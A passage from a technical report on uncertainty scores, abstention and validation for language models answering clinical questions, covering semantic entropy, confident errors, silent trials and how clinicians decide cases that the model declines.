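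Suppose a small model makes 20 errors in 100 questions, 5 of them consistent across samples, and a larger model makes 10 errors, also with 5 consistent. The larger model is more accurate, but a disagreement score could catch only 50% of its errors, compared with 75% of the small model's. The fall in errors caught between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the radiology study fits this pattern. There would probably be fewer consistent errors at temperature 1 than at 0.5, because answers agree more often at the lower temperature.

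Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on each kind of error separately, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the researchers' choice of wrong answers whose samples all agreed. These had the lowest possible entropy, so right answers could at best tie with them. The result therefore doesn't show how well semantic entropy performs on an ordinary mix of errors.

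### Tests on misconceptions and confident errors

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare semantic entropy with probes of the model's internal activations, trained on right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy, computed from five samples at temperature 0.7, had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the probes. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.61, so the samples rarely differed in meaning in either case.

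The gap between the two methods is probably smaller on ordinary questions. On three standard question sets, Cho and colleagues tested another score that doesn't use internal activations, the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. With Qwen2-7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on activations. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC fell to 0.48. The probes also had an easier task than semantic entropy. They judged right and wrong answers supplied by the researchers, while semantic entropy depends on answers the model writes.

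Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, selected cases by confidence instead. They put 22,267 short factual questions to five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and called an answer confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. When they sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 to each question that a model had answered confidently but wrongly, 68.4% of the errors persisted with Mistral-7B and 72.3% with Qwen3-8B.

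The researchers then took 500 confident wrong answers and 500 confident right ones from each of these two models and tried to separate them by how well ten samples agreed. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, barely better than chance. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the share of persistent errors to 44% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen, but the AUROC rose only to 0.548 and 0.525, presumably because the right answers became less stable too.

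These figures apply only to confident errors, which made up 5% to 16% of the five models' errors. Repeated sampling is more likely to reveal the rest. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 on models tuned to follow instructions, but this doesn't hold for all such models. Semantic entropy reached 0.76 in the women's health study with GPT-4o, which is also tuned to follow instructions.

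### How post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes a model's answers less varied. Huang and colleagues gave the same questions to the base version of each of their five models. The base versions each gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers, while the post-trained versions each gave 560 to 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain because one table in the paper shows a 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B and another shows a 10-fold rise.

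The researchers also followed one Llama model through the stages of its post-training, for which the developers had published every intermediate version:

| Stage | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After imitating example answers | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
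| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confident right answers also became more common, from 6.5% of questions to 24.6%. Post-training made the model more certain overall, but confident wrong answers increased by a larger factor.

The preference stage shows how this can happen. The model trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method minimises

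$$-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this stage. The value keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training always rewards a wider gap, although the pull weakens as the gap widens. This is true even if the model never learned the fact in question.

A wider gap between logits can turn an inconsistent error into a consistent one. In the sotorasib example, the logits for C and D differed by 1, so the model chose C 73% of the time, and ten samples would all agree on C only 4% of the time. With a gap of 4, it would choose C 98% of the time, and all ten samples would agree on it 83% of the time. If the wider gap favoured D, the system would usually get ten matching wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found gaps of more than 4 in the last layers of Mistral-7B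 when it answered confidently, whether it was right or wrong.

Capping $\beta\Delta$ during training reduced confident errors by 35% compared with the standard method after eight passes through the preference data, but by only 2% after one pass. A hospital that uses a commercial model can't make this change itself.

The narrowing extends beyond factual questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which each stage of post-training reduced the variety of a model's output, including in creative writing. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward harms calibration. Under such a reward, a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance.

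There is less evidence on large commercial models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. A builder who uses one of those models can use labelled local cases to count how often its unanimous answers are wrong.

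### When disagreement does not mean an error

Suppose a clinician asks for the maximum adult dose of paracetamol. Of ten sampled answers, five are 1 g, the usual limit for a single dose, and five are 4 g, the usual limit for a day. Each is right under one reading of the question, but the entropy is 0.69. A question can also have several acceptable answers under a single reading. For example, guidelines accept several drug classes as first choices for high blood pressure. If ten answers about which drug to start split four, three and three among these classes, the entropy is 1.09. The system may then decline to answer even though all ten answers were acceptable.

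Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested how well uncertainty scores work when both are present. Many of their questions had several valid answers, and they counted an answer as right if it matched any of them. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite under the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed little on ambiguous ones. They cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on agreement are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no ambiguity.

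Semantic entropy doesn't identify ambiguous questions well. With Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted whether a question was ambiguous with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for classifiers based on internal activations.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by considering several interpretations $C$ of the question $X$:

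$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\left[H(Y \mid X, C)\right]$$

The left side is the entropy of the answers $Y$ over all interpretations. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the interpretation is fixed, which counts as ignorance. The other term is the entropy due to ambiguity. If the model always answers 1 g when asked about a single dose and 4 g when asked about a day, the last term is 0 and all 0.69 comes from ambiguity. The question about sotorasib has only one sensible reading, so all of its 0.61 entropy counts as ignorance.

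This distinction affects how the system should handle a case. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the clinician what they meant rather than refer the case to a colleague, who would face the same ambiguity. If several treatments are acceptable, it could list them all. But separating the terms doesn't reveal consistent errors, because both terms are 0 for them.

### Does semantic entropy measure ignorance?

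In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that semantic entropy captures only the randomness in a model's output and misses its lack of knowledge. One reason they give is that converting logits into probabilities discards the logits' overall level, so logits of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1. They believe this level indicates how well the model has learned a subject. A model could then give five matching answers to each of two questions, with an entropy of 0 both times, despite having trained on plenty of text about one subject and very little about the other.

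A language model's probabilities only compare an answer with the model's other possible answers. They would represent real uncertainty only if the training text matched the world perfectly and the model matched the training text perfectly.

Their alternative, also called Semantic Energy, uses the logits directly. For a cluster $C$ among $n$ sampled answers, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with logits $z_{i,t}$, the score is

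$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

A lower score indicates more certainty. Five matching one-word answers score −12 if their logits are 12 and −2 if their logits are 2, so the answers with the lower logits count as less reliable.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on English and Chinese factual questions with two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B. When all sampled answers agreed, the score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy is always 0 in these cases, so its AUROC is 0.50. The published figures imply that 14% to 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Over all questions, the score raised AUROC by 3 to 6 points. It also outperformed semantic entropy when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, which is some evidence that the problem extends to reasoning models.

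The method's weakness is that training doesn't fix the level of the logits, since adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energy only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the network. The score could therefore work well on one model and poorly on another.

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, which are arbitrary errors. Tan and colleagues' results on inconsistent errors support that narrower claim. Defenders can also argue that the spread of answers reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, not just randomness. When a model answers G12C seven times and G12D three times, better training on the subject would remove the split.

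Part of this dispute is about terms. Splitting entropy by interpretation classifies the sotorasib disagreement as epistemic, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues, who compare several models, call the spread within one model aleatoric and reserve "epistemic" for differences between models. Ma and colleagues are still right that an entropy of 0 doesn't show that the model has the right answer. The defenders' claim is sound but isn't enough for a hospital, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the model would repeat it.

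### Checks for answers that agree

Asking the same model to reconsider is a poor way to catch consistent errors. When Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B review its answers, the review removed only 4.9% of the confident errors and lost almost a fifth of the right answers. The checks below use information that the sampled answers don't contain.

| Check | Access needed | Consistent errors it can catch | Consistent errors it is likely to miss |
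|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probe | Activations and labelled answers | Learned errors similar to its training examples | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Final-layer entropy | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Errors where the model gave other tokens some probability | Errors where it gave them almost none |
| Semantic Energy | Raw logits | Errors on subjects the model has barely learned | Misconceptions common in the training text |
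| Second model | Answers only | Errors and misreadings specific to one model | Misconceptions that both models learned |
| Retrieved sources | Answers and a maintained document library | Outdated advice and misconceptions that a source contradicts | Errors that the sources repeat or don't cover |

None of these checks would reliably catch the child's wrong weight, because 990 mg is the correct dose for a patient of 66 kg. Catching the error requires an ordinary software rule that compares the weight with the child's age or earlier records.

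**Internal probes** performed best when their training questions resembled the test questions. On consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same question set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on a different one. Cho and colleagues found a larger drop, with probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaging 0.39 to 0.66 on other sets. Training on several sets together raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. The labelling is manageable, since a simple classifier for Qwen2-7B reached 0.87 on TruthfulQA with 100 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400. A hospital would still need to test a probe on answers from its own model.

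**Final-layer entropy** measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In Huang and colleagues' test on confident answers, it had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. Rejecting the 20% of these answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen, so more than 20% of the remaining answers were still wrong. Commercial services that return probabilities for only a few tokens don't provide enough to compute this entropy exactly. Semantic Energy needs even more access because it uses the overall level of the logits, which conversion to probabilities removes.

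**A second model** can be used with any commercial service. Hamidieh and colleagues compare the main model's answers with those of other models instead of pooling them all. If the main model's answer is always "pulmonary embolism" and three of four other models always give a different answer, the main model's disagreement with itself is 0, but its average disagreement with the others is 0.75.

They tested this score on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with ten samples per question, two from each model. On all ten sets of tasks, its average AUROC was higher than that of ten samples from one model. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

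The gain was small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with many valid answers, but the gain would also be small if the models had learned the same misconceptions. Models may share fewer errors on other questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a consistent error. They also trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

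**Retrieved sources** are the most direct check for an outdated guideline, because the system can compare the answer with the current text. They also help with rare facts. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong about obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 among possible next tokens, compared with 6 for better-known subjects. More sampling would seldom produce an answer ranked that low. None of these studies tested retrieval as a check on consistent errors. The system should make the comparison after sampling, because if the document is already in the prompt, all ten answers may repeat it, which lowers the disagreement score whether or not the document is correct.

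Any of these checks also withholds some right answers. In the invented table used to choose a threshold, 500 answers were unanimous and 10 of them were wrong. Suppose a second model disagrees with 9 of the 10 wrong answers and with 20% of the 490 right ones. Handing over every case where the models disagree adds 107 handoffs and prevents 9 errors. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handoff, the check is worthwhile, because 9 errors are as bad as 180 handoffs. If the second model disagreed with 40% of the right answers, the check would add 205 handoffs and do more harm than good.

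## Validating the system before clinical use

A team that has compared scores, judges, thresholds and extra checks on a set of labelled cases can't use the same cases to show that the finished system works, because the chosen combination did best partly by suiting those cases. Validation needs new cases, and the team has to decide what result would be good enough before seeing any of them.

### The order of the steps

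Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants the system to answer drug questions. The team would take these steps in order:

1. Write down the intended use: who asks, which questions and patients the system covers, and what happens to a declined case. For example, pharmacists may ask about doses and interactions for adult inpatients, while questions about children go straight to a specialist.
2. Freeze everything that can change an answer or a score. This includes the model version, prompt, sampling settings, equivalence judge, threshold and any document library. A commercial model name that always points to the latest version won't do, so the team needs a dated version.
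3. Set acceptance criteria in writing. For example, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among answered cases must be below 2%, no displayed answer may contain an error that could cause severe harm, and coverage must be at least 40%.
4. Collect local cases that nobody used in development, ideally every eligible question from a later period, including the vague and badly worded ones.
5. Have clinicians who didn't build the system mark the answers without seeing the scores. They should also mark the answers that the system withheld, so that the team knows how many right answers it lost.
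6. Run a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care.

The team should audit the equivalence judge before step 2, since the audit may lead them to change the judge. If the system fails at step 5 and the team lowers the threshold, they should test the new threshold on a fresh set of cases.

### What each measure shows and hides

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones, but it doesn't determine the error rate among displayed answers. In the invented table of 1,000 questions used to choose a threshold, AUROC is 0.87. If the system displays an answer only when at least nine of ten samples agree, 3.4% of displayed answers are wrong. If every wrong answer in that table occurred twice, AUROC would still be 0.87, but 6.5% of displayed answers would be wrong.

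The usual measure of calibration error sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every dangerous case. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the model gives every patient a 5% chance of having one. Its calibration error is 0. But the model is 95% confident that each patient has no embolism, so a threshold on uncertainty would probably let all 1,000 answers through, including wrong answers for all 50 patients who have one.

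*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that predict 25 conditions from intensive care records and chest X-rays. These were not language models, but the measures are the same. The calibration error of the main model averaged 2.1% over all patients and 49.2% over the patients who had the condition. The second figure shows that the model gave many patients with a condition a low probability of having it, but it doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated, because the perfectly calibrated model in the embolism example would score 95%. Letting the model abstain when uncertain didn't help on average. Its AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without was 0.739 with no abstention and 0.705 when averaged over different levels of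 abstention.

Accuracy among answered questions best reflects what a user experiences, but a system can raise it by answering only easy questions. Most of the accuracy gain in the radiology study came from this shift toward easier questions. The team should therefore report coverage alongside accuracy, both overall and for each kind of question.

None of these measures distinguishes a harmless error from a lethal one. Suppose systems A and B each answer 400 questions. A makes 12 errors, all trivial. B makes four, two trivial and two tenfold overdoses. B is more accurate (99% against 97%), but if clinicians rate an overdose as 20 times as bad as a trivial error, the weighted error total is 12 for A and 42 for B. These weights are a judgement, so the criteria should also limit the number of severe errors directly.

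It is harder to measure whether the system deferred the right cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* counts a deferral as the absence of a decision, not as a correct action, because there were no clinically validated labels for when deferring is appropriate. A hospital can have its own clinicians label which cases in a sample the system should defer.

### How many cases are enough

As in the audit of the judge, about 300 cases without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. In general, the upper bound after $n$ answers without an error is

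$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Only answered cases count towards $n$. In the radiology study, GPT-4o answered 47% of questions at the stricter threshold. At that rate, a team would need about 640 questions to get 300 answers. The number answered varies by chance, so a team that wants to be more than 90% sure of reaching 300 needs about 680.

Even a few errors change the result considerably:

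| Errors | Upper bound with 300 answered cases | Answered cases needed for a 1% bound | Questions needed at 47% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | 640 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | 1,340 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 | 1,650 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 | 2,230 |

Requiring no errors in 300 answers would also reject many good systems. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. If the team instead marks 1,049 answered cases and allows five errors, the same system passes 57% of the time. A looser limit takes far fewer cases to test. If the limit is 5%, the system can make up to eight errors in 300 answered cases and still pass.

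These bounds assume that the cases are independent. Ten questions about one patient tell the team less than ten questions about ten patients.

Each subgroup that matters needs its own count. If only 30 of the 300 correct answers concern patients with kidney failure, the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is 9.5%. Showing an error rate below 1% in each of six specialties takes about 300 error-free answers in each, or 1,800 in total. If the team wants 95% confidence in all six bounds at once, it needs 477 in each.

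Coverage can also differ a lot between groups. In the radiology study, GPT-4o answered 5 of 60 CT questions. At that rate, it would take 3,600 CT questions to get 300 answers. A hospital that can't collect that many should leave CT out of the intended use.

### Eleven specialties, one average

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested how much uncertainty scores vary between fields of medicine. The researchers gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from two datasets. One dataset supplied 145 questions in each of six common specialties, and the other between 106 and 372 in each of five less common fields. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options reshuffled each time, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from the options it chose.

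Semantic entropy did better overall than token probabilities or stated confidence, but a model's AUROC was a poor guide to whether it should be used. In a run at temperature 1, Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.868 and answered 42% of the questions correctly, while the reasoning model s1.1-32B had an AUROC of 0.852 and answered 84% correctly. To reach a 5% error rate among answered cases, Llama would have to withhold 56% of its answers even with a perfect uncertainty score, compared with 12% for s1.1-32B.

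Testoni and Calixto also tested three OpenAI models. These are some of the results for GPT-4.1, with the number of wrong answers worked out from the accuracy:

| Field | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers, approximately | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 6 | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 15 | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 18 | 0.75 |
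| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 25 | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 130 | 31% | 89 | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was almost equally accurate in clinical psychology and laboratory science, but its uncertainty score distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better in psychology. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The 0.95 figure depends on about six wrong answers. The difference between cardiology and neurology isn't statistically clear either, with 15 to 18 errors in each field.

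The drop in speech and language pathology is too large to be chance. All ten open models also scored between 27% and 35% in this field, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The drop could mean that the models have very little knowledge of the field or that some of the reference answers are wrong. A team that finds a subgroup like this in its own test should check the answer key before concluding that the model is at fault.

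The researchers also built prediction sets meant to contain the right option 90% of the time. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, met the target overall (90.1%) but reached only 86.2% in infectious diseases. With about 145 questions, a shortfall of that size could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B reached 85.5% overall and missed the target in all six specialties tested, which is much stronger evidence of a real problem.

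### Tests with a missing fact

In ordinary use, some questions will lack information needed to answer them. The MedAbstain benchmark, described in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tests how models handle such questions, using 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini removed the most important fact, and one with both changes.

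GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the original AMBOSS questions correctly when asked to reason first. With the key fact removed and an option to abstain added, it answered 65% correctly and never abstained, so it gave a wrong answer to about a third of the questions. In the benchmark's tables, all four OpenAI models, even the weakest, have an abstention rate of exactly zero on AMBOSS. Such uniformity may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers.

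Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, abstained too often. It declined to answer 56% of the complete questions, compared with 66% of the altered ones. Giving it the option to abstain cut the share of complete questions it answered correctly from 46% to 25%, while accuracy on those it did answer rose only to 57%. With four worked examples in the prompt, it abstained on 17% of complete questions and 30% of altered ones. Test results for one prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

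The researchers conclude that offering an option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty more than removing a key fact does. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because they measured uncertainty by the number of options in a prediction set, and the option to abstain adds one to every list. For GPT-4.1-nano with reasoning, the average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71.

The altered questions need human labels because a clinician could still answer some of them with confidence. In one clinical review, annotators found 11 such questions, along with 38 on which a clinician would have deferred. A test that expected abstention on every altered question would have marked answers to those 11 as failures. The Qwen model under review abstained on 5 of the 38, but the sample is so small that its true abstention rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%.

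### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which give the model a list that contains the right answer. A clinician's question has no such list.

Multiple-choice tests also bypass the equivalence judge, so a system could do well on one and still treat 5 mg and 50 mg as the same answer in use. Ten answers to a question with four options can have an entropy of at most 1.37, compared with 2.30 for free text, so a threshold tuned on exam questions has no clear meaning for free-text answers.

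Exam questions are also simpler than clinical practice. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) cite work by Yao and colleagues in which models that did well on MedQA struggled with more complex clinical scenarios modelled on medical students' practical exams. Multiple-choice benchmarks can rule out weak models and uncertainty scores with little effort, but only local free-text cases can show whether the system is ready for clinical use.

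### Biases in the evaluation

Test questions that were in a model's training data make the model look better than it is. The model may repeat a memorized answer in all ten samples, which raises both accuracy and coverage, so the hospital would also expect too few handoffs. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%. Local questions written after the model's training ended avoid this problem.

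Tuning on the test set has a similar effect. Suppose a builder tries 20 prompts, each with a true error rate of 5% and errors unrelated to the others'. If 200 answers from each prompt are marked, the best of the 20 will typically show an error rate of only 2% to 2.5%. This can also happen gradually if a team keeps reusing one test set over several months.

Automated marking adds its own errors. Garcia and colleagues list three known biases of models that evaluate other models. These models can favour an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. Length is a particular concern because it also affects small entailment classifiers. If length influences both the uncertainty score and the correctness mark, AUROC partly measures length.

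An automated marker can also make the upper bound too low. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers as right, then recording no errors in 300 answers gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the true error rate, not 1%. The team can estimate how often the marker accepts wrong answers by having clinicians check a random sample of the answers it passed. The sample has to be large, because few of those answers will be wrong.

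Clinicians also vary in how they mark answers, and Garcia and colleagues recommend blinding, randomisation and structured marking forms. The team should have two clinicians mark each answer and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of answers, a claimed error rate of 1% depends heavily on who settled the disagreements.

### The silent trial

A system that performs well on stored cases can still fail on live ones, for instance because a blood result arrives after the question is asked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that doesn't affect patient care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* notes that these trials capture the true mix of cases and workflow, which older data may not.

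*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the software hid the predictions from clinicians. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays, month by month.

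The same volume would be adequate, but not generous, for a system that abstains. At 47% coverage, 1,052 questions give about 494 answers, and if all are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%. A single month gives about 82 answers and a bound of 3.6%, so monthly figures could reveal a sudden failure but not a small decline.

Besides errors and coverage, the team should record how long answers take, how often data are missing and how often questions fall outside the intended use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar list, plus calibration and subgroup results, for models that help choose heart drugs. Coverage on live cases also shows how much work the system will create. With 60 questions a day and 47% coverage, it would hand about 32 to colleagues each day.

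Results from a hidden trial can inform a system's configuration and safety documentation, as they did for a chest X-ray system in a UK project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

A question-answering system is harder to test silently than one that reads X-rays, because nobody types questions into software that shows them no answer. The pharmacy could instead use the questions that arrive on its advice line. A pharmacist has already answered each one, so the team can also measure how often the pharmacists' answers were wrong. But people may phrase questions differently for a colleague than for a computer.

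The right answer can be hard to establish. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images, in which a case counted as an obstruction if the patient had surgery. The researchers acknowledge that surgery also depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. For drug questions, independent marking is safer than assuming that the clinician did the right thing.

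There is no agreed standard for running these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review found huge variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reached a similar conclusion. A hospital therefore has to write its own protocol, including what staff should do if a hidden answer reveals a danger to a patient.

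### How little prospective evidence exists

Prospective tests of abstention by language models are very rare. The studies of semantic entropy in women's health and radiology used stored questions and images. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* used synthetic cases and states that deployment would require prospective evaluation and explicit criteria for escalating a case.

Evidence from live use is scarce for medical AI in general. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three devices for clinical effectiveness. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also describe a major gap in local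 evidence of performance, equity and safety.

A hospital that introduces an abstaining language model today can't rely on another hospital's results. Its own silent trial, in which clinicians never see the outputs, can't show whether they would trust a wrong answer more because the system sometimes declines, or what they would do with a declined case. Before putting the system into routine use, the hospital should study both questions in a supervised trial where clinicians do see the outputs.

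## Handing declined cases to a clinician

When a model declines a case, a clinician still has to make the decision and can also be wrong. The error rate among answered cases doesn't include the clinician's errors, so a hospital needs an error rate that covers both answered and declined cases.

### The combined error rate

Let $c$ be coverage, $e_{\text{shown}}$ the share of final decisions that are wrong when the clinician has seen an answer, and $e_{\text{declined}}$ the share that are wrong when the system has declined. The combined error rate is

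$$E = c\,e_{\text{shown}} + (1-c)\,e_{\text{declined}}$$

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the system answered 70, got 6 of them wrong, and declined 30. If users accept every displayed answer and clinicians get 9 of the declined cases wrong, the total is 15 errors. The model alone would have gotten 20 wrong, so the handoff reduces errors. But if clinicians working without the system would get only 12 of the 100 wrong, the hospital would make fewer errors without the system.

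Many evaluations don't measure $e_{\text{declined}}$. They use clinicians' error rate from ordinary work instead, although declined cases may be harder. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public to look for animals in wildlife camera images that an AI model had deferred. When the model's answer was hidden, people were right on 66% of the images the model had labelled correctly, but on only 51% (about chance) of those it had got wrong.

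The assumption also fails if the abstention itself changes how people decide.

### The experiment with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians in nine US states, mostly physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of three common causes, or none of them. For each cause, the clinician rated how likely it was and decided whether to give the matching treatment, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

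Clinicians had no AI assistance for the first three cases. For the other six, a model trained on chest X-rays and patient records scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the patient having the condition.

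The researchers used the true diagnoses, not an uncertainty score, to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold. About 90% of those 28 were wrong, so the filter was far better than any disagreement score. The table shows clinicians' decisions on those 28 conditions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the result without AI.

| | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
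|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| True conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments that wrong advice had caused. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common after a deferral as after a misleading prediction. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the model deferred.

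Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right. On those conditions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighting the two sets of conditions by their numbers gives these combined error rates for treatment:

| Arrangement | Combined error rate |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 26.9% |
| Every prediction shown | 25.4% |
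| Misleading predictions withheld | 22.8% |
| Misleading predictions withheld, if clinicians had decided those conditions as well as they did without AI | 21.4% |

Abstention therefore helped overall, though less than a simulation based on clinicians' ordinary accuracy would have predicted.

The evidence that abstention causes missed conditions is weaker than the evidence that wrong advice does harm. The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and abstention brought it almost back to its level without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of either rise. The researchers compared each group only with the results without AI, so they didn't test whether the recovery in treatment accuracy from 50%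 to 55% could be due to chance.

### Why clinicians may miss more after an abstention

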